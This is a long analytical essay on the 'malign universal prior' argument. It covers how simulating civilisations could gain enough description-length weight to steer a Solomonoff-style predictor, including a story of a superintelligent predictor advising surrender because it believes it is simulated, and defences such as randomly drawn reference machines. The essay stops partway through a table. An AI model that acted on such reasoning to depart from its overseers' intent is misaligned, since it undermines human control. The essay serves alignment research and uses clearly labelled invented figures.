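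In his example, a machine has ten states, two work tapes and one input tape, all in binary. Its heads can read 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 combinations of symbols, so the machine has 10 · 8 = 80 separate output instructions. Each instruction is to write a 0, to write a 1, or to write nothing. The inhabitants therefore face 3^80 equally likely rules, and guessing the right one costs

80 · log2(3) ≈ 127 bits.

The inhabitants have about a 1 in 10^38 chance of guessing correctly, however clever they are. Even if they know that the seventh state matters most in their universe, they can't infer from this what the machine prints in that state. Randomising doesn't help either, because betting on a single rule succeeds on a fraction 3^(−80) of the machines that contain them, and choosing among all the rules at random succeeds with the same probability on every machine.

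The number of bits a guess takes depends on the number of states. With the same tapes, a two-state machine has 16 output instructions and a guess takes 25 bits, while four states take 51 bits and 22 states take 279. On Cohen's machine, the tiny universes that Christiano hoped for would therefore need fewer bits for the output rule as well as for the physics.

Cohen also argued from symmetry. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0, so the inhabitants cannot know which way their efforts will push the prediction. Christiano answered that a wrong guess wastes an attempt but doesn't mislead the predictor. Suppose the inhabitants try to send 0100111 and their machine reverses every bit. It prints 1011000, which fails to match the camera at the first bit, so the predictor discards the program. Only programs in which the guess was right survive.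 This seems correct, and it reduces the symmetry problem to a one-bit penalty.

Christiano's main reply was again that the bits needed to specify an output rule count against the direct hypothesis too. None of the 3^80 rules in the example reads the data from one particular camera, because that requires many additional states to find the camera and decode what it records. For illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all rules extended in this way read a given camera, and that a fraction 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. With those numbers, the simulators would have a 400-bit advantage from the output rule alone.

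Cohen accepted that some output rules need more additional states than others, but not that deliberate effort gives the inhabitants an advantage, because their guesses about the output tape can be no better than the true distribution of rules. The two positions are closer than they look, since Cohen calculated the penalty for the simulators' guess and Christiano compared it with the penalty for the direct hypothesis. That comparison determines which hypothesis comes out ahead. But Christiano chose the 1,000 and the 600 arbitrarily, and no one has calculated either number for an actual machine. He also conceded that the camera comes earlier in history and that its surroundings contain fewer interesting things to confuse it with, but he thought both effects were small.

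The result depends on how the machine's output is defined. If the output is always a copy of the first work tape, the machine has no output instructions, so the 127 bits disappear. Simulators who worked out which kind of machine they were on would know where to write. The direct program would still need code to find the camera and move its data to that tape, because physics alone won't put the data there. On this machine, the simulators could therefore gain up to 127 bits that the direct hypothesis does not.

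A cellular automaton that outputs the successive values of one fixed cell would help them in the same way if they could control the cell and the output began late enough. A language with good tools for searching a simulated world would instead let a program find the camera using fewer bits. These comparisons are also derivations. The choice between a write-only tape, a copied tape and a fixed cell can shift the margin by more than 100 bits, even though all three appear natural and textbooks choose between such designs for convenience.

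### Are we clueless about the shortest programs?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anybody can usefully make these estimates. He thinks we are close to clueless about which programs are shortest on an arbitrary universal machine, and that attempts to guess feel like making things up. He was writing about a proposal to use the universal prior in anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world, and didn't discuss the margin, but his objection applies to it directly.

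Most writers on the subject assume that the shortest program first simulates a world and then extracts data from it with what Carlsmith calls a claw. They often also assume that separate parts of the program do these two jobs, so their lengths can be added. Xu's 6 + 8 + 2 bytes is such a sum, and so is every estimate in this section that treats physics and the output rule separately.

Carlsmith finds the first assumption more plausible than the second. A program could use the same bits twice, for example by reading the string that encodes the laws of physics again as the coordinates of a place. Specifying that place would then take almost no extra bits, and no one inside that universe could have guessed why. More generally, he suspects that people mistake the programs that come to mind for all possible programs.

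Carlsmith's examples also show how much a person's weight depends on notation. Suppose that a million identical people wake up in numbered rooms, and that a program picks one out by writing the room number in binary. On his machine, which has a three-character alphabet, each character in a program divides its weight by three. Room 1 needs one character and room 10 needs four (1010), so a person in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of a person in room 10. If the program wrote numbers as rows of strokes, the ratio would be 3^9, or 19,683. Carlsmith calls the example a caricature, since the shortest program for picking out a person probably has nothing to do with room numbers. But whatever method that program uses will depend on the machine in a similar way.

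Carlsmith answers the objection that all practical reasoning approximates an ideal by arguing that a quick estimate of expected value is a smaller version of the full calculation, whereas guesses about the universal prior have no such connection to the prior itself. The mathematics of description length partly supports him. We can show that a description length is at most 848 bits by writing a program of that length, but showing that it is at least 848 bits requires ruling out every shorter program. Chaitin proved that any given formal system can do this only up to some fixed length. The margin is the difference between two description lengths, so upper bounds on both don't determine its sign. If the direct hypothesis takes at most 1,040 bits and the simulator hypothesis at most 848, the margin could still be anywhere between −848 and 1,040 bits.

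Someone who accepts Carlsmith's view about cluelessness has no grounds to call the prior either malign or safe on a particular small machine.

Christiano avoids the problem by not adding up lengths. He challenged Cohen to describe any plausible rule that outputs a camera's data, and claimed that he could always find a simpler rule whose output an advanced civilisation would control. This kind of argument would work on any machine that kept the second rule shorter than the first, even if nobody knew either length. But it compares only two ways of reading data from a simulated world, and leaves out the length of the worlds' own laws. If the simulators live in the Game of Life and the camera doesn't, the comparison must also include the laws of both universes, and the length of those laws varied by 720 bits from one language to another.

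## Simulators who live under the same physical laws as their target

Changing the language can alter the length of a universe's laws by hundreds of bits, but this affects the margin only if the simulators and the predictor live under different laws. Xu considers such cases in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, where he says that the outcome depends a lot on whether the other universe is simpler than ours. Wei Dai dropped the assumption that the laws differ in a reply to Cole Wyeth, an AIXI researcher who had rejected the malign-prior argument. Wyeth quotes the reply in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, an April 2025 post in which he retracts part of that rejection.

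### Cancelling the laws

Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes are deterministic, follow the same laws P, and differ only in their starting conditions. The simulators have colonised their universe and can run a trillion simulations of the predictor's planet in parallel. He pictures each simulation as a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events.

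Write K(a | b) for the number of bits it takes to describe a to a machine that already has b. The direct program then has length

K(P) + K(starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the planet | P and starting conditions),

and the simulator program has length

K(P) + K(simulators' starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | P and simulators' starting conditions).

A pointer is the part of a program that locates the data. The simulators' technology and plans take no extra bits, because they develop from the starting conditions under the physical laws P. Both sums include K(P), so subtracting one from the other removes it. K(P) is probably the term that varies most between machines, because languages differ so much in which mathematics they make easy to write.

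The remaining terms still depend on the machine, but within tighter limits. If both universes begin in the same kind of simple state, their starting conditions should take about the same number of bits. Both pointers describe places in the same kind of space, filled with the same kind of matter. Both programs already contain P, so the same routine for turning its equations into a list of objects and positions works for either pointer. People can also build computers under P, and a program could write its pointer in the code of one of those computers. The number of bits needed to get from P to that code limits how much the choice of reference machine can lengthen either pointer, just as exec limits it in Python.

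Suppose the 1,040 and 1,000 bits on the invented machine U break down as follows, and the mathematics of P is awkward to write on another machine, Y.

| Part | Direct, on U | Simulators, on U | Direct, on Y | Simulators, on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws P | 600 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Pointer | 340 | 300 | 355 | 318 |
| Total | 1,040 | 1,000 | 1,365 | 1,328 |

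P is 300 bits longer on Y, but the margin falls only from 40 bits to 37. If the simulators instead had their own laws, and these took 600 bits on both machines, their program on Y would be 1,028 bits long and the margin would be 337 bits.

A machine can still reverse the result by shortening only one pointer. For example, if Y had a command for reading from early in a universe's history that shortened the direct program's pointer by 50 bits and left the simulators' pointer unchanged, the margin would be −13. A command for finding planets wouldn't reverse the result, because Dai's simulations are planets too, so the command would shorten both pointers.

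Sharing the target's laws also limits the simulators' resources. Xu's simulators might live in a universe with far more computing power than ours, whereas Dai's have only what P allows. Unless P allows unlimited computation, Dai's simulators may be unable to compute another universe of the same size from its beginning. They would then have to guess the planet's history, and a copy that gets even one bit of the camera's record wrong is ruled out.

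### How much a trillion copies are worth

Dai's argument requires simulating civilisations to be common. He argues that a civilisation at the predictor's stage is fairly likely to run simulations later, and that those that do would run enough to more than make up for those that never do. Suppose that one in a thousand runs a trillion simulations, spread evenly over planets like the predictor's. Then there are a billion simulated copies for each real planet. If a pointer to a copy is as long as a pointer to a planet, the simulators lead by log2(10^9), or about 30 bits. This calculation doesn't use program lengths, so the result is the same on every machine that treats the two kinds of pointer alike.

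Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations give a civilisation a trillion times the weight of one. The arithmetic supports him in some cases. Pointers are self-delimiting, so the weights of all the places in a universe add up to at most 1. If one simulation is at a place that takes 30 bits to describe, at most about a billion places can have descriptions that short, and further copies can raise the total weight by at most a factor of about a billion. With a 50-bit place, a factor of a trillion is possible, but the simulators would have to fill about a thousandth of all the places that could have descriptions that short.

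Extra copies therefore add weight in proportion to their number only if most locations have descriptions of about the same length. If the simulators instead rely on one conspicuous location, the other copies add little weight, and the choice of machine matters again because it affects which locations have short descriptions.

Wyeth credits Abram Demski with a related doubt. Life has to evolve, spread and build before it can simulate anything, and pointing to such a late time may take too many bits. A typical time around t takes at least log2(t) bits to specify. If the simulations run a hundred times later in their universe's history than the predictor does in its own, the delay adds about 7 bits. If they run 10^20 times later, it adds about 66, which is more than the 30-bit lead. The simulators could wait for a date with a short description, but which late dates have one depends partly on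 the machine. A program could search for intelligent life instead of specifying a date, but then it would no longer need the simulators to find the predictor.

A commenter on Wyeth's post asked whether the simulators might live in the predictor's future. They would have records of what it observed, so they could copy the data without simulating anything. The starting conditions would cancel along with P, and the two hypotheses would differ only in whether they point to the camera or to a later copy of its record. It is less clear what the simulators would gain, since they already live with the consequences of the decision they would be trying to influence.

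Dai also considers what happens as observations accumulate. Normally, each intervention that fails to occur would count against the simulations. He suggests that the simulators could stop a simulation some time after its intervention and use the resources to simulate a fresh copy of the planet in its current state, so that their share of the weight never falls. Wyeth answers that a complete description of a simulation must include the moment of intervention. He expects the pivotal moments to have short descriptions, but few moments can, since fewer than 1,024 can have descriptions under ten bits. Interventions must therefore become rare, and the predictor eventually learns not to expect them. But Wyeth concedes that the description lengths of moments grow very slowly, so the possibility of intervention could affect the predictor for many years.

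Spreading interventions over time has another disadvantage for the simulators. Each simulation predicts the true bits until its intervention. If the simulators divide their weight evenly among a thousand moments, only a thousandth of it supports the false prediction at the first moment, and the rest supports the true one.

### Simulators under different laws

When the simulators have their own laws Q, their program must contain Q and also single out the predictor's universe and planet. Wyeth at first thought this made their program longer than the direct one. He changed his mind because the simulators copy only decision-makers. Their pointer only has to distinguish among inhabited planets, whereas the direct pointer must also exclude places like the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, since the universal prior includes no assumption that its data come from a thinking being's sensors.

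Let A be the number of bits that the direct program spends on this. If specifying P and the planet costs both sides about the same, then

margin ≈ A − K(Q).

This leaves out the simulators' starting conditions, motives and output rule, all of which count against them.

Wyeth doesn't know which term is larger, but he argues that A can't be much larger than K(Q). Intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so anyone who has Q can describe intelligence as the thing that fills that universe. The direct program could use that description too. If turning the description into a search takes r bits, then A is at most K(Q) + r and the margin is at most about r. This argument requires a machine that, unlike V_S, lets any program use Q.

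With the earlier interpreters of 150 and 200 bits, a change of machine could shorten either term by up to 150 bits or lengthen it by up to 200. Suppose that r is 20 on every machine, and that on U, K(Q) is 300 and A is 250, which gives a margin of −50. A machine that cuts K(Q) to 150 also cuts A to at most 170, so the margin rises to at most 20, rather than the 100 it would reach if A stayed at 250. No such limit applies in the other direction. A machine with a short command for finding thinking beings could cut A to 100 and leave K(Q) at 300, for a margin of −200. If it also lengthened K(Q) by the full 200 bits, the margin would be −400. On Wyeth's reasoning, then, a machine can handicap these simulators far more than it can help them.

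The bits needed to specify P may not cancel completely, because the simulators choose which universes to copy by their own standard of simplicity. A commenter pointed out that people build whatever universal machine looks simple under their own physics, and that in some universes this machine makes the universe look more complex than it is. Simulators with a better standard would gain an advantage equal to the difference in bits.

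Michael Cohen estimated the bits for a similar comparison in his exchange with Christiano. He allowed 18 bits for the simulators to emerge, 18 for the output not to start before they emerge, 40 for them to guess the output rule well, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data streams, and 5 for them to decide to deviate. The total is 96 bits, against 30 for a program that picks out important data streams directly, which gives the direct program a 66-bit advantage. He considered these figures rough and thought that an hour's work might change the 40-bit estimate to anything between 18 and 150. Christiano replied, as he had about cameras, that a civilisation could deliberately produce patterns that are easier to specify, such as the sequence that occurs most often.

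Wyeth also requires the simulators' universe to be simple. This requirement matters a great deal when K(Q) appears in the margin, but not in Dai's version, where both programs contain P however long it is. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

### Counting simulations without a universal machine

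David Matolcsi's November 2024 version of Christiano's argument, one of the variations amdemski lists in *malign prior arguments*, presents the universal prior as a special case of a simpler problem. In his story, people must choose between fighting a neighbouring alien civilisation and accepting its demands, and they ask an honest, superintelligent predictor which choice their president will approve of ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, the answer is war. But the predictor reasons that short simulations of itself at such a moment take few resources to run, so there may be millions of them for each real case. It infers that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and will show it a disappointed president if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

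Matolcsi thinks it doesn't matter whether tiny Turing machines can contain civilisations, because the simulators could live in universes like ours and run more simulations. This argument doesn't need a universal machine if the number of copies is finite, because the predictor can count them. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many of both simulated and unsimulated copies, and their ratio is undefined until someone assigns them weights that add up to 1. One way is to weight each moment of experience by the description length of its universe and of its place there. This uses the universal prior, so the choice of machine matters again, although Matolcsi finds the weighting of places very strange.

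One commenter replied that the simulation hypothesis fits every possible observation and so reveals nothing about the simulators' values. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligence with enough computing power could learn a little about the distribution of those values, and that a little would be enough. A second commenter accepted Matolcsi's argument as a correct generalisation but doubted both versions, because people easily misjudge description lengths by intuition and nobody had turned the original argument into a calculation. A third suggested designing the predictor to optimise only for giving accurate answers to its makers in the real world, so that its performance in simulations would not count.

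Matolcsi thinks the problem is mainly that the question asks for a probability, while the people care about expected value. Far more may depend on a decision in the real world than on the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute. If the simulated copies outnumber the real one by a billion to one, but a billion times as much depends on the real decision, the two factors cancel. The 30-bit lead calculated from Dai's assumptions would then give the simulators no advantage in the decision.

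Wyeth traces the problem to the universal prior, which ignores that a physical device inside the world is making the predictions. A "naturalised" predictor would take this into account, so it would save most of the A bits and make simulators under different laws much less likely. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that such a predictor might solve Christiano's original problem but would leave another, which it calls simulation warfare. Alien civilisations could spend part of their resources guessing the data that a naturalised predictor might have seen, then build predictors of the same kind and feed them those data. The original predictor would still have to estimate how many of its copies aliens controlled, and Dai's simulators could make as many copies as their resources allowed.

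## Machines the simulators can predict and machines chosen at random

The prior depends on which machine a predictor uses, and simulators who know the machine can exploit this. If their universe takes 128 bits to describe in one language and 848 in another, they have no reason to treat users of the two languages alike.

### Aiming at the right predictors

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu's simulators weight each decision by how much influence they could gain over it and by how short the description of their own universe is on the predictor's machine. They then output the data that accompany some of those decisions. They can't predict well everywhere, because no method beats the universal prior across all possible data streams. But they lose nothing by predicting badly for lifeless universes, or for people who never consult a universal prior.

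Christiano's story about a civilisation whose physics is a 22-state Turing machine presents this reasoning from the civilisation's point of view. The civilisation has simulated an astronomical number of others and knows which models of computation they tend to invent. Perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to a Turing machine. The inhabitants see nothing deep about Turing machines, so they find it suspicious that their own physics is such a small one. They take this as inconclusive evidence that they exist inside the calculations of someone who defined a universal prior with Turing machines.

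The simulators might act on the idea with a probability of only 1 per cent, which adds about 7 bits to the simulator hypothesis. They sample civilisations at random and collect the data streams those civilisations feed to their predictors. Then they reweight each stream by the probability of the simulators' own universe under that predictor's prior, and by how much they value corrupting the prediction.

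Michael Cohen objected that a rational civilisation that gives a goal 1 per cent of its concern doesn't pursue that goal with 1 per cent probability. Christiano answered that randomising is only one strategy the civilisation could use, and that he expects it to find a better one.

The reweighting strongly favours some machines over others. A universe described by the table of a 22-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes 284 bits. Suppose the same universe takes 304 bits on a machine based on LISP (an invented figure). Each LISP user then gets about a millionth of the weight of each Turing-machine user, so LISP would have to be about a million times as common to attract the same effort. If the difference were 50 bits, LISP would have to be about 10^15 times as common.

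### For every machine, some universe

Christiano's malign-prior argument needs only the claim that, on every machine, the simulators in some universe beat the direct hypothesis. The universe can differ from machine to machine, because a predictor uses only one machine. Someone might defend the argument with a much stronger claim, that the simulators in one particular universe beat the direct hypothesis on every machine. The invented lengths below satisfy the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

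| Machine | Simulators in universe A | Simulators in universe B | Simulators in universe C | Direct hypothesis | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 bits | 1,280 bits | 1,260 bits | 1,040 bits | 40 |
| Second | 1,300 bits | 1,010 bits | 1,240 bits | 1,040 bits | 30 |
| Third | 1,250 bits | 1,290 bits | 1,020 bits | 1,040 bits | 20 |

Each universe loses on two of the three machines, but none of the machines is safe from a malign prior. Showing that universe A is 260 bits behind on the second machine therefore doesn't show that the second machine's prior is benign.

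A change of machine therefore affects the two sides differently. The direct hypothesis has to describe one particular world, even if the machine makes that world awkward to describe. The simulators' side can rely on whichever suitable universe has the shortest description. Suppose there are a thousand suitable universes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having a short enough description to beat the direct hypothesis on a given machine. If these chances are independent, all thousand fail on only about one machine in 23,000. Assuming independence favours the simulators, since a machine that makes one cellular automaton long to describe probably does the same to many others.

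Even the weaker claim is false if it covers all universal machines. V_D runs the direct hypothesis after a single input bit, so no universe of simulators can outweigh that hypothesis on V_D. The claim is plausible only for machines not built to favour the direct hypothesis.

### The anthropic update in bits

The anthropic update reduces the number of bits simulators need to single out this predictor's data from all the streams they might imitate. If simulators consider only a fraction f of predictors, they can give each of those 1/f times as much weight, which saves log2(1/f) bits.

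Xu guesses that targeting predictors on suitable machines contributes 20 to 30 bits and that targeting important decisions contributes another 10. The total of 30 to 40 bits could account for the whole 40-bit margin on the invented machine U.

A critic once argued that the part of the update due to the machine would cancel out. Simulators whose universe is short on a machine V would care mostly about worlds that are short on V, and would lose interest in other worlds by about as many bits as they saved. Christiano replied that the predictor's own prior is also defined on V, so both hypotheses include the same bits for the predictor's world. The direct program must then pick out an important prediction in that world, one that uses V, and finally the particular stream. Simulators who consider only important predictions on V skip the first two of these choices. The critic accepted this. (A program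 might also make the update directly, without any simulators, if it could describe the machine briefly enough.)

The simulators keep their advantage as the stream gets longer, although a commenter under Xu's post argued that it would go to zero because the choice of language would correlate with what the stream contains. The stream may well reveal the language, but the direct hypothesis loses weight when it does. The direct hypothesis is in effect a collection of programs that read different cameras. Once the data show that the predictor uses V, the programs for cameras connected to other machines drop out, leaving only a fraction f of the collection's weight. Simulators who never copied those cameras lose nothing, so their gain in the odds remains, though it becomes tiny compared with the length of the stream.

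This part of the update exists only because predictors use different machines. If other civilisations have no agreed definition of a natural machine either, f may be very small. If they all settled on the same machine, f would be 1 and the 20 to 30 bits would shrink to zero. Simulators would then know which machine to aim at, but this would save them no bits because it would exclude no predictors. An agreed definition of a natural machine would therefore weaken the simulators a little, even if nobody could calculate the margin on that machine.

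### The minimum over languages

Xu's estimate for the Game of Life uses the shortest of four programs, which is 6 bytes long. This is correct for a predictor who uses the language that program is written in. A predictor who uses the language of the 96-byte program has to count 96 bytes, because simulators can't shorten a program on a machine they didn't choose.

Simulators who concentrate on the 6-byte language stop imitating the data of people who use the 96-byte one, so for those people the anthropic update lowers the simulators' weight instead of raising it. If a civilisation gives one predictor in a million a million times its former weight, it has none left for the others, and its average weight over all predictors is unchanged. The update can threaten predictors in general only if other civilisations specialise in other machines.

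A particular predictor runs on a fixed machine, so what matters is the length of the shortest program on that machine for any universe with agents. For a user of the 96-byte language, the question is whether some universe with agents other than the Game of Life has a 6-byte program in that language. Both languages have the same number of six-byte strings, about 281 trillion. A language in which none of them produces the Game of Life might have one that produces a universe just as likely to contain agents, or it might use them all for arithmetic and text. Nobody has searched to find out. Xu's figure therefore makes most sense as a guess about the length of the shortest program for a suitable universe on a typical machine, with the Game of Life standing in for that universe. The 6-byte program doesn't support that guess for any language other than its own.

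### Rare machines

A rarer machine gives a larger update to anyone who targets it. The update is 40 bits if one predictor in 10^12 uses the machine, and 50 bits if one in 10^15 does. But targeting a rarer machine also gains less, because fewer predictors use it.

Suppose a civilisation picks a target machine at random, in proportion to its number of users. It picks this machine with probability f, so specifying that choice takes log2(1/f) bits, which exactly cancels the update. A machine's rarity therefore helps simulators only if they have a particular reason to choose that machine. Christiano's civilisation has such a reason, because its own physics has an unusually short description on Turing machines.

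Even with such a reason, a civilisation will simulate other universes only if it can influence enough predictions to justify the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10^20 important predictions and it must influence at least 10^8 of them. Then no civilisation targets a machine used for less than one in 10^12 of these predictions, and the part of the update due to the machine can't exceed 40 bits. A machine that only one predictor uses would offer the largest update, but no civilisation would find it worth targeting.

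Christiano argued in another discussion that if few civilisations try to manipulate the prior, each can gain a lot of influence, and that more will join in until manipulators hold most of the weight. A machine with few users should attract fewer manipulators, so each one can expect a larger share of the influence. Choosing an obscure machine is therefore safe only if simulating its users takes more resources than the influence is worth.

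### A machine drawn at random

All this assumes that simulators can find out which machine a predictor will use. One participant in the discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use a universal prior and the power needed to understand one well enough to control it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

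Xu proposes a defence in which the people who run the predictor make their choice of machine hard to predict by basing it on very precise historical data. They might list 2^k machines and use k bits from the last digits of old temperature readings to select one. To predict the choice, the simulators would have to simulate that history in detail.

Suppose that one predictor in a billion uses each machine on the list. Simulators who can predict the machine gain 30 bits by targeting its users. If they know only the list, they have to target a group 2^k times as large, so they lose k of those bits. With k = 10 they keep 20 bits, and with k = 30 they keep none. Using more than 30 random bits to choose the machine doesn't reduce the gain further, because simulators can always treat all predictors alike.

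The simulators also keep the 10 bits for importance, since a random draw doesn't hide the fact that much depends on the decision. If 30 of their 40 bits of margin on U come from targeting the machine, a hidden random draw cuts the margin to 10 bits, which still puts them ahead by 1,024 to 1. If the margin on U were 25 bits, losing the same 30 would put them 5 bits behind. A hidden draw is therefore enough only if the simulators would lose without knowing the machine.

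The data must not reveal the draw either. Xu lists the particular machine in use among the things that the observations behind an important decision contain. If the k bits are truly random and the camera records them, the direct program needs k extra bits to specify them. Simulators can generate many possible histories, discard those in which the draw selects a machine that doesn't suit them, and copy only the rest. This restores the k bits that the draw was supposed to take away. A picture of the predictor's source code could be enough to let them do this.

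A random choice is also useless if it leaves program lengths unchanged. For example, a machine with 16 instructions might give each one its own four-bit code. There are about 2 × 10^13 ways to assign the codes, so choosing one at random takes about 44 random bits. But every program has the same length under every assignment, so simulators don't need to know which one the predictor uses.

The length of a universe's shortest program can differ only so much between machines on such a list. If a routine of m bits can produce any machine on the list from its k-bit number, then each machine can run any other through an interpreter of roughly m + k bits. With m = 60 and k = 20, a universe's shortest program can be at most about 80 bits longer on one machine than on another. A difference of several hundred bits would require a list with very different machines, or a great many of them.

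### Drawing one machine or averaging over the list

Simulators who can't foresee the draw could aim at the average over the machines on the list. By the theorem on averaging, this average is also a universal prior, so we can compare using the average with drawing one machine. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,024 machines and the direct hypothesis takes 1,040 bits on each. A simulator program from a specialist universe takes 1,000 bits on one machine and 1,300 on each of the others. A simulator program from a generalist universe takes 1,030 bits on every machine. These lengths already account for the simulators' inability to target the machine that will be drawn.

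| Method | Margin for the specialist | Margin for the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one machine | 40 bits with probability 1/1,024, otherwise −260 | 10 bits |
| Average all 1,024 priors | 30 bits | 10 bits |

If the predictor's owners average over the machines, the specialist loses only 10 bits compared with its best machine, so it is certain to beat the direct hypothesis. If they draw one machine at random instead, the specialist wins about one time in a thousand. Drawing is therefore a much better defence against a specialist than averaging, but neither method stops the generalist.

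When the machine is drawn at random and kept hidden, a single civilisation can be confident of influence only if its universe has a short program on most of the machines. Without the draw, a short program on one machine was enough. But the predictor is exposed to every civilisation at once. If each of the 1,024 machines has its own specialist civilisation with a 1,000-bit program, one of them is 40 bits ahead whichever machine is drawn. The draw then helps only by removing the bits that civilisations gain from targeting a particular machine.

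A random draw can also put the direct hypothesis at a disadvantage. If the chosen machine lengthens the description of the predictor's world by 100 bits, the simulators' hypothesis can still use whichever universe has a short description on that machine. This is a reason to draw only from ordinary programming languages. But a thousand languages provide only 10 bits of choice. A 30-bit draw needs about a billion machines, and a computer would have to generate most of them.

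### Cheap histories and cooperation between universes

Xu's first caveat is that precise histories may be easy to simulate in some universes. A universe with far more computing power than the predictor's can still have a short program, and one such universe is enough for the caveat to apply. If simulators reproduce the camera's record by computing the predictor's whole world exactly, they also compute the draw. The defence therefore works only against simulators who get the record right but not the rest of history.

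Christiano thinks exact historical simulation may be the hardest part of the simulators' task. He grants that this difficulty could make the actual universal prior benign once conditioned on real data. He doesn't think it protects a system that only reasons about what the universal prior would predict, because such a system can't tell whether a simulated history is exact any better than the simulators can.

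The second caveat is that civilisations in separate universes could coordinate. They can't communicate, but each could predict what the others would do and act as if they had made an agreement, which philosophers call acausal cooperation. One specialist among 1,024 has so little chance of its machine being drawn that it may not try. If all of them push for the same compromise, each gains something whichever machine is drawn, so they have a reason to try again. Cooperation doesn't recover the lost bits of targeting, because no specialist knows which predictors will draw its machine. Generalists gain more from cooperation because their weights add up on every machine. Together, 1,024 equally short generalists have 1,024 times the weight of one, a gain of 10 bits.

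Xu describes a similar arrangement for a hundred universes whose simulators have equal influence and conflicting aims. Each universe's simulators have a 1 per cent chance of trying to influence the prediction, so they can expect a hundredth of the resources at stake. The lower probability adds about 7 bits to each simulator hypothesis, but the hundred hypotheses together have as much weight as a single hypothesis about a civilisation that is certain to act.

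Christiano expects civilisations to reach such compromises, though he calls this a minority view. A sceptic in the same discussion asked for a model of possible worlds in which such trade is rational. Another participant cited Critch's theorem that two programs with limited computing power can prove things about each other if each has the other's source code. Civilisations in separate universes would have to reconstruct each other's source code by simulation, so cooperation would add to the computation they need, which Xu's defence is meant to increase.

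## Machines given information about themselves or the world

The anthropic update saves simulators bits because they imitate only the data that matter to someone who uses the universal prior. Michael Cohen argued that a program could make the same update without containing any agents. The program would draw hypotheses at random from the universal prior, discard every data stream that nobody uses for an important decision, and print one of the rest. Cohen saw no possibility of a treacherous turn in this program, since no one chooses what it prints.

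### The update without agents

Cohen didn't know how to write this program, but he presumed that it was short because the idea is short to state. His program and the simulators' program must both pick out this camera from all the important streams, so the bits needed for that cancel. The remaining difference in length depends on how each program describes the same distribution. The first describes it as the universal prior restricted to streams that matter to decision-makers, and the second as something that civilisations sometimes output. Christiano added that if the second description is shorter, the simulators control every important prediction, and that if it is longer, they control at most a tiny fraction. Cohen broadly agreed.

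Christiano objected that Cohen's program has to describe the prior within the prior. To sample hypotheses on a machine V, a program running on V needs a self-interpreter, meaning an interpreter for V written in V's own language. It must also return its output as data that the program can examine. Christiano expected this to take far more bits than specifying the simplest universes with life.

Cohen answered that simulators face the same overhead, because an advanced civilisation needs computers and so its physics must support universal computation. He thought worlds that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that organise themselves into life, and he counted the updated prior as a simple computation.

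The overhead differs slightly, though. A civilisation can build its interpreter for V long after it evolves, using what it learns by simulating predictors, so the interpreter adds nothing to the length of the program. Nothing about matter that merely happens to compute selects this computation over others, so the bits that select it add to the length of Cohen's program. A civilisation selects it out of interest in other people's predictions, and Cohen allowed only 15 bits for that.

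### Long and short self-interpreters

Cohen's program takes s + t bits, where s is the length of the self-interpreter and t is the number of bits that describe the test for important decisions. He estimated 96 bits in total for the simulators and 30 for his own program. If the test takes 25 bits (an invented figure), his estimate leaves only 5 bits, or about one instruction, for the self-interpreter.

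| Self-interpreter | Cohen's program | Simulators | Simulators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 bits (invented) | 425 bits | 96 bits | 329 bits |
| 182 bits (Chaitin's LISP) | 207 bits | 96 bits | 111 bits |
| 5 bits (one instruction) | 30 bits | 96 bits | −66 bits |

The lead changes sign when the self-interpreter takes 71 bits. The machine in the last row has a command that runs another program for the same machine and returns its output. If the designer gives this command one of 32 five-bit codes, making room for it lengthens every other instruction by about 0.05 bits, so a program of a hundred instructions grows by about 5 bits. On these figures, the outcome depends on whether the machine has such a command, which language designers add for convenience. LISP and Python have one, unlike a bare Turing machine.

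Christiano had another reply, which works for any value of s. A program that can search many worlds for important predictors can also search them for messages that civilisations have left for such a program to find. Both searches need the self-interpreter, so its length doesn't affect the comparison between them. The search for messages also saves most of the bits for motives, because such messages would exist mainly where somebody wanted to influence a predictor.

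Cohen pointed out that the program would also need rules for turning a physical mark into bits and for choosing between messages that disagree. He granted that messages could be rarer than predictors and still be easier to describe, just as prime numbers are rarer than numbers with fewer than six factors but probably simpler to search for. He tentatively guessed that the search for messages and the search for predictors differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Christiano thought the search for messages was clearly shorter.

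If it is 10 bits shorter, it takes 20 bits on the machine with the self-call. The one-instruction call would then reduce the simulators' lead over Cohen's program from 329 bits to 10.

### Source code and physics at low cost

A designer could also supply information about the predictor on purpose. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested this in a comment on Jessica Taylor's post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. According to Kosoy, the designer first has to bring the correct hypothesis to roughly the same probability as the malign ones, and then has to make the system act well while both remain possible.

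For the first part, Kosoy would let hypotheses use the agent's source code while adding few bits to their length. A hypothesis could then find where in spacetime this code exists and read the data that arrive there. She would perhaps also supply models of physics, or bridge rules, which link physical events to the agent's sensor data. Every program, including the simulators', could use these items, unlike the hypothesis built into the mirror machine.

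The invented breakdown from before can show which terms shrink. In it, the laws P take 600 bits, the starting conditions take 100, and the pointer takes 340 for the direct hypothesis and 300 for simulators under the same laws. Suppose that simulators under other laws also take 1,000 bits, with 210 for their own laws, 700 for the choice of P and its starting conditions, and 90 for the choice of this predictor among those they copy. If the source code takes no bits to specify, a 30-bit search for it replaces each pointer.

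| Free information | Direct hypothesis | Simulators, same laws | Simulators, other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,040 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
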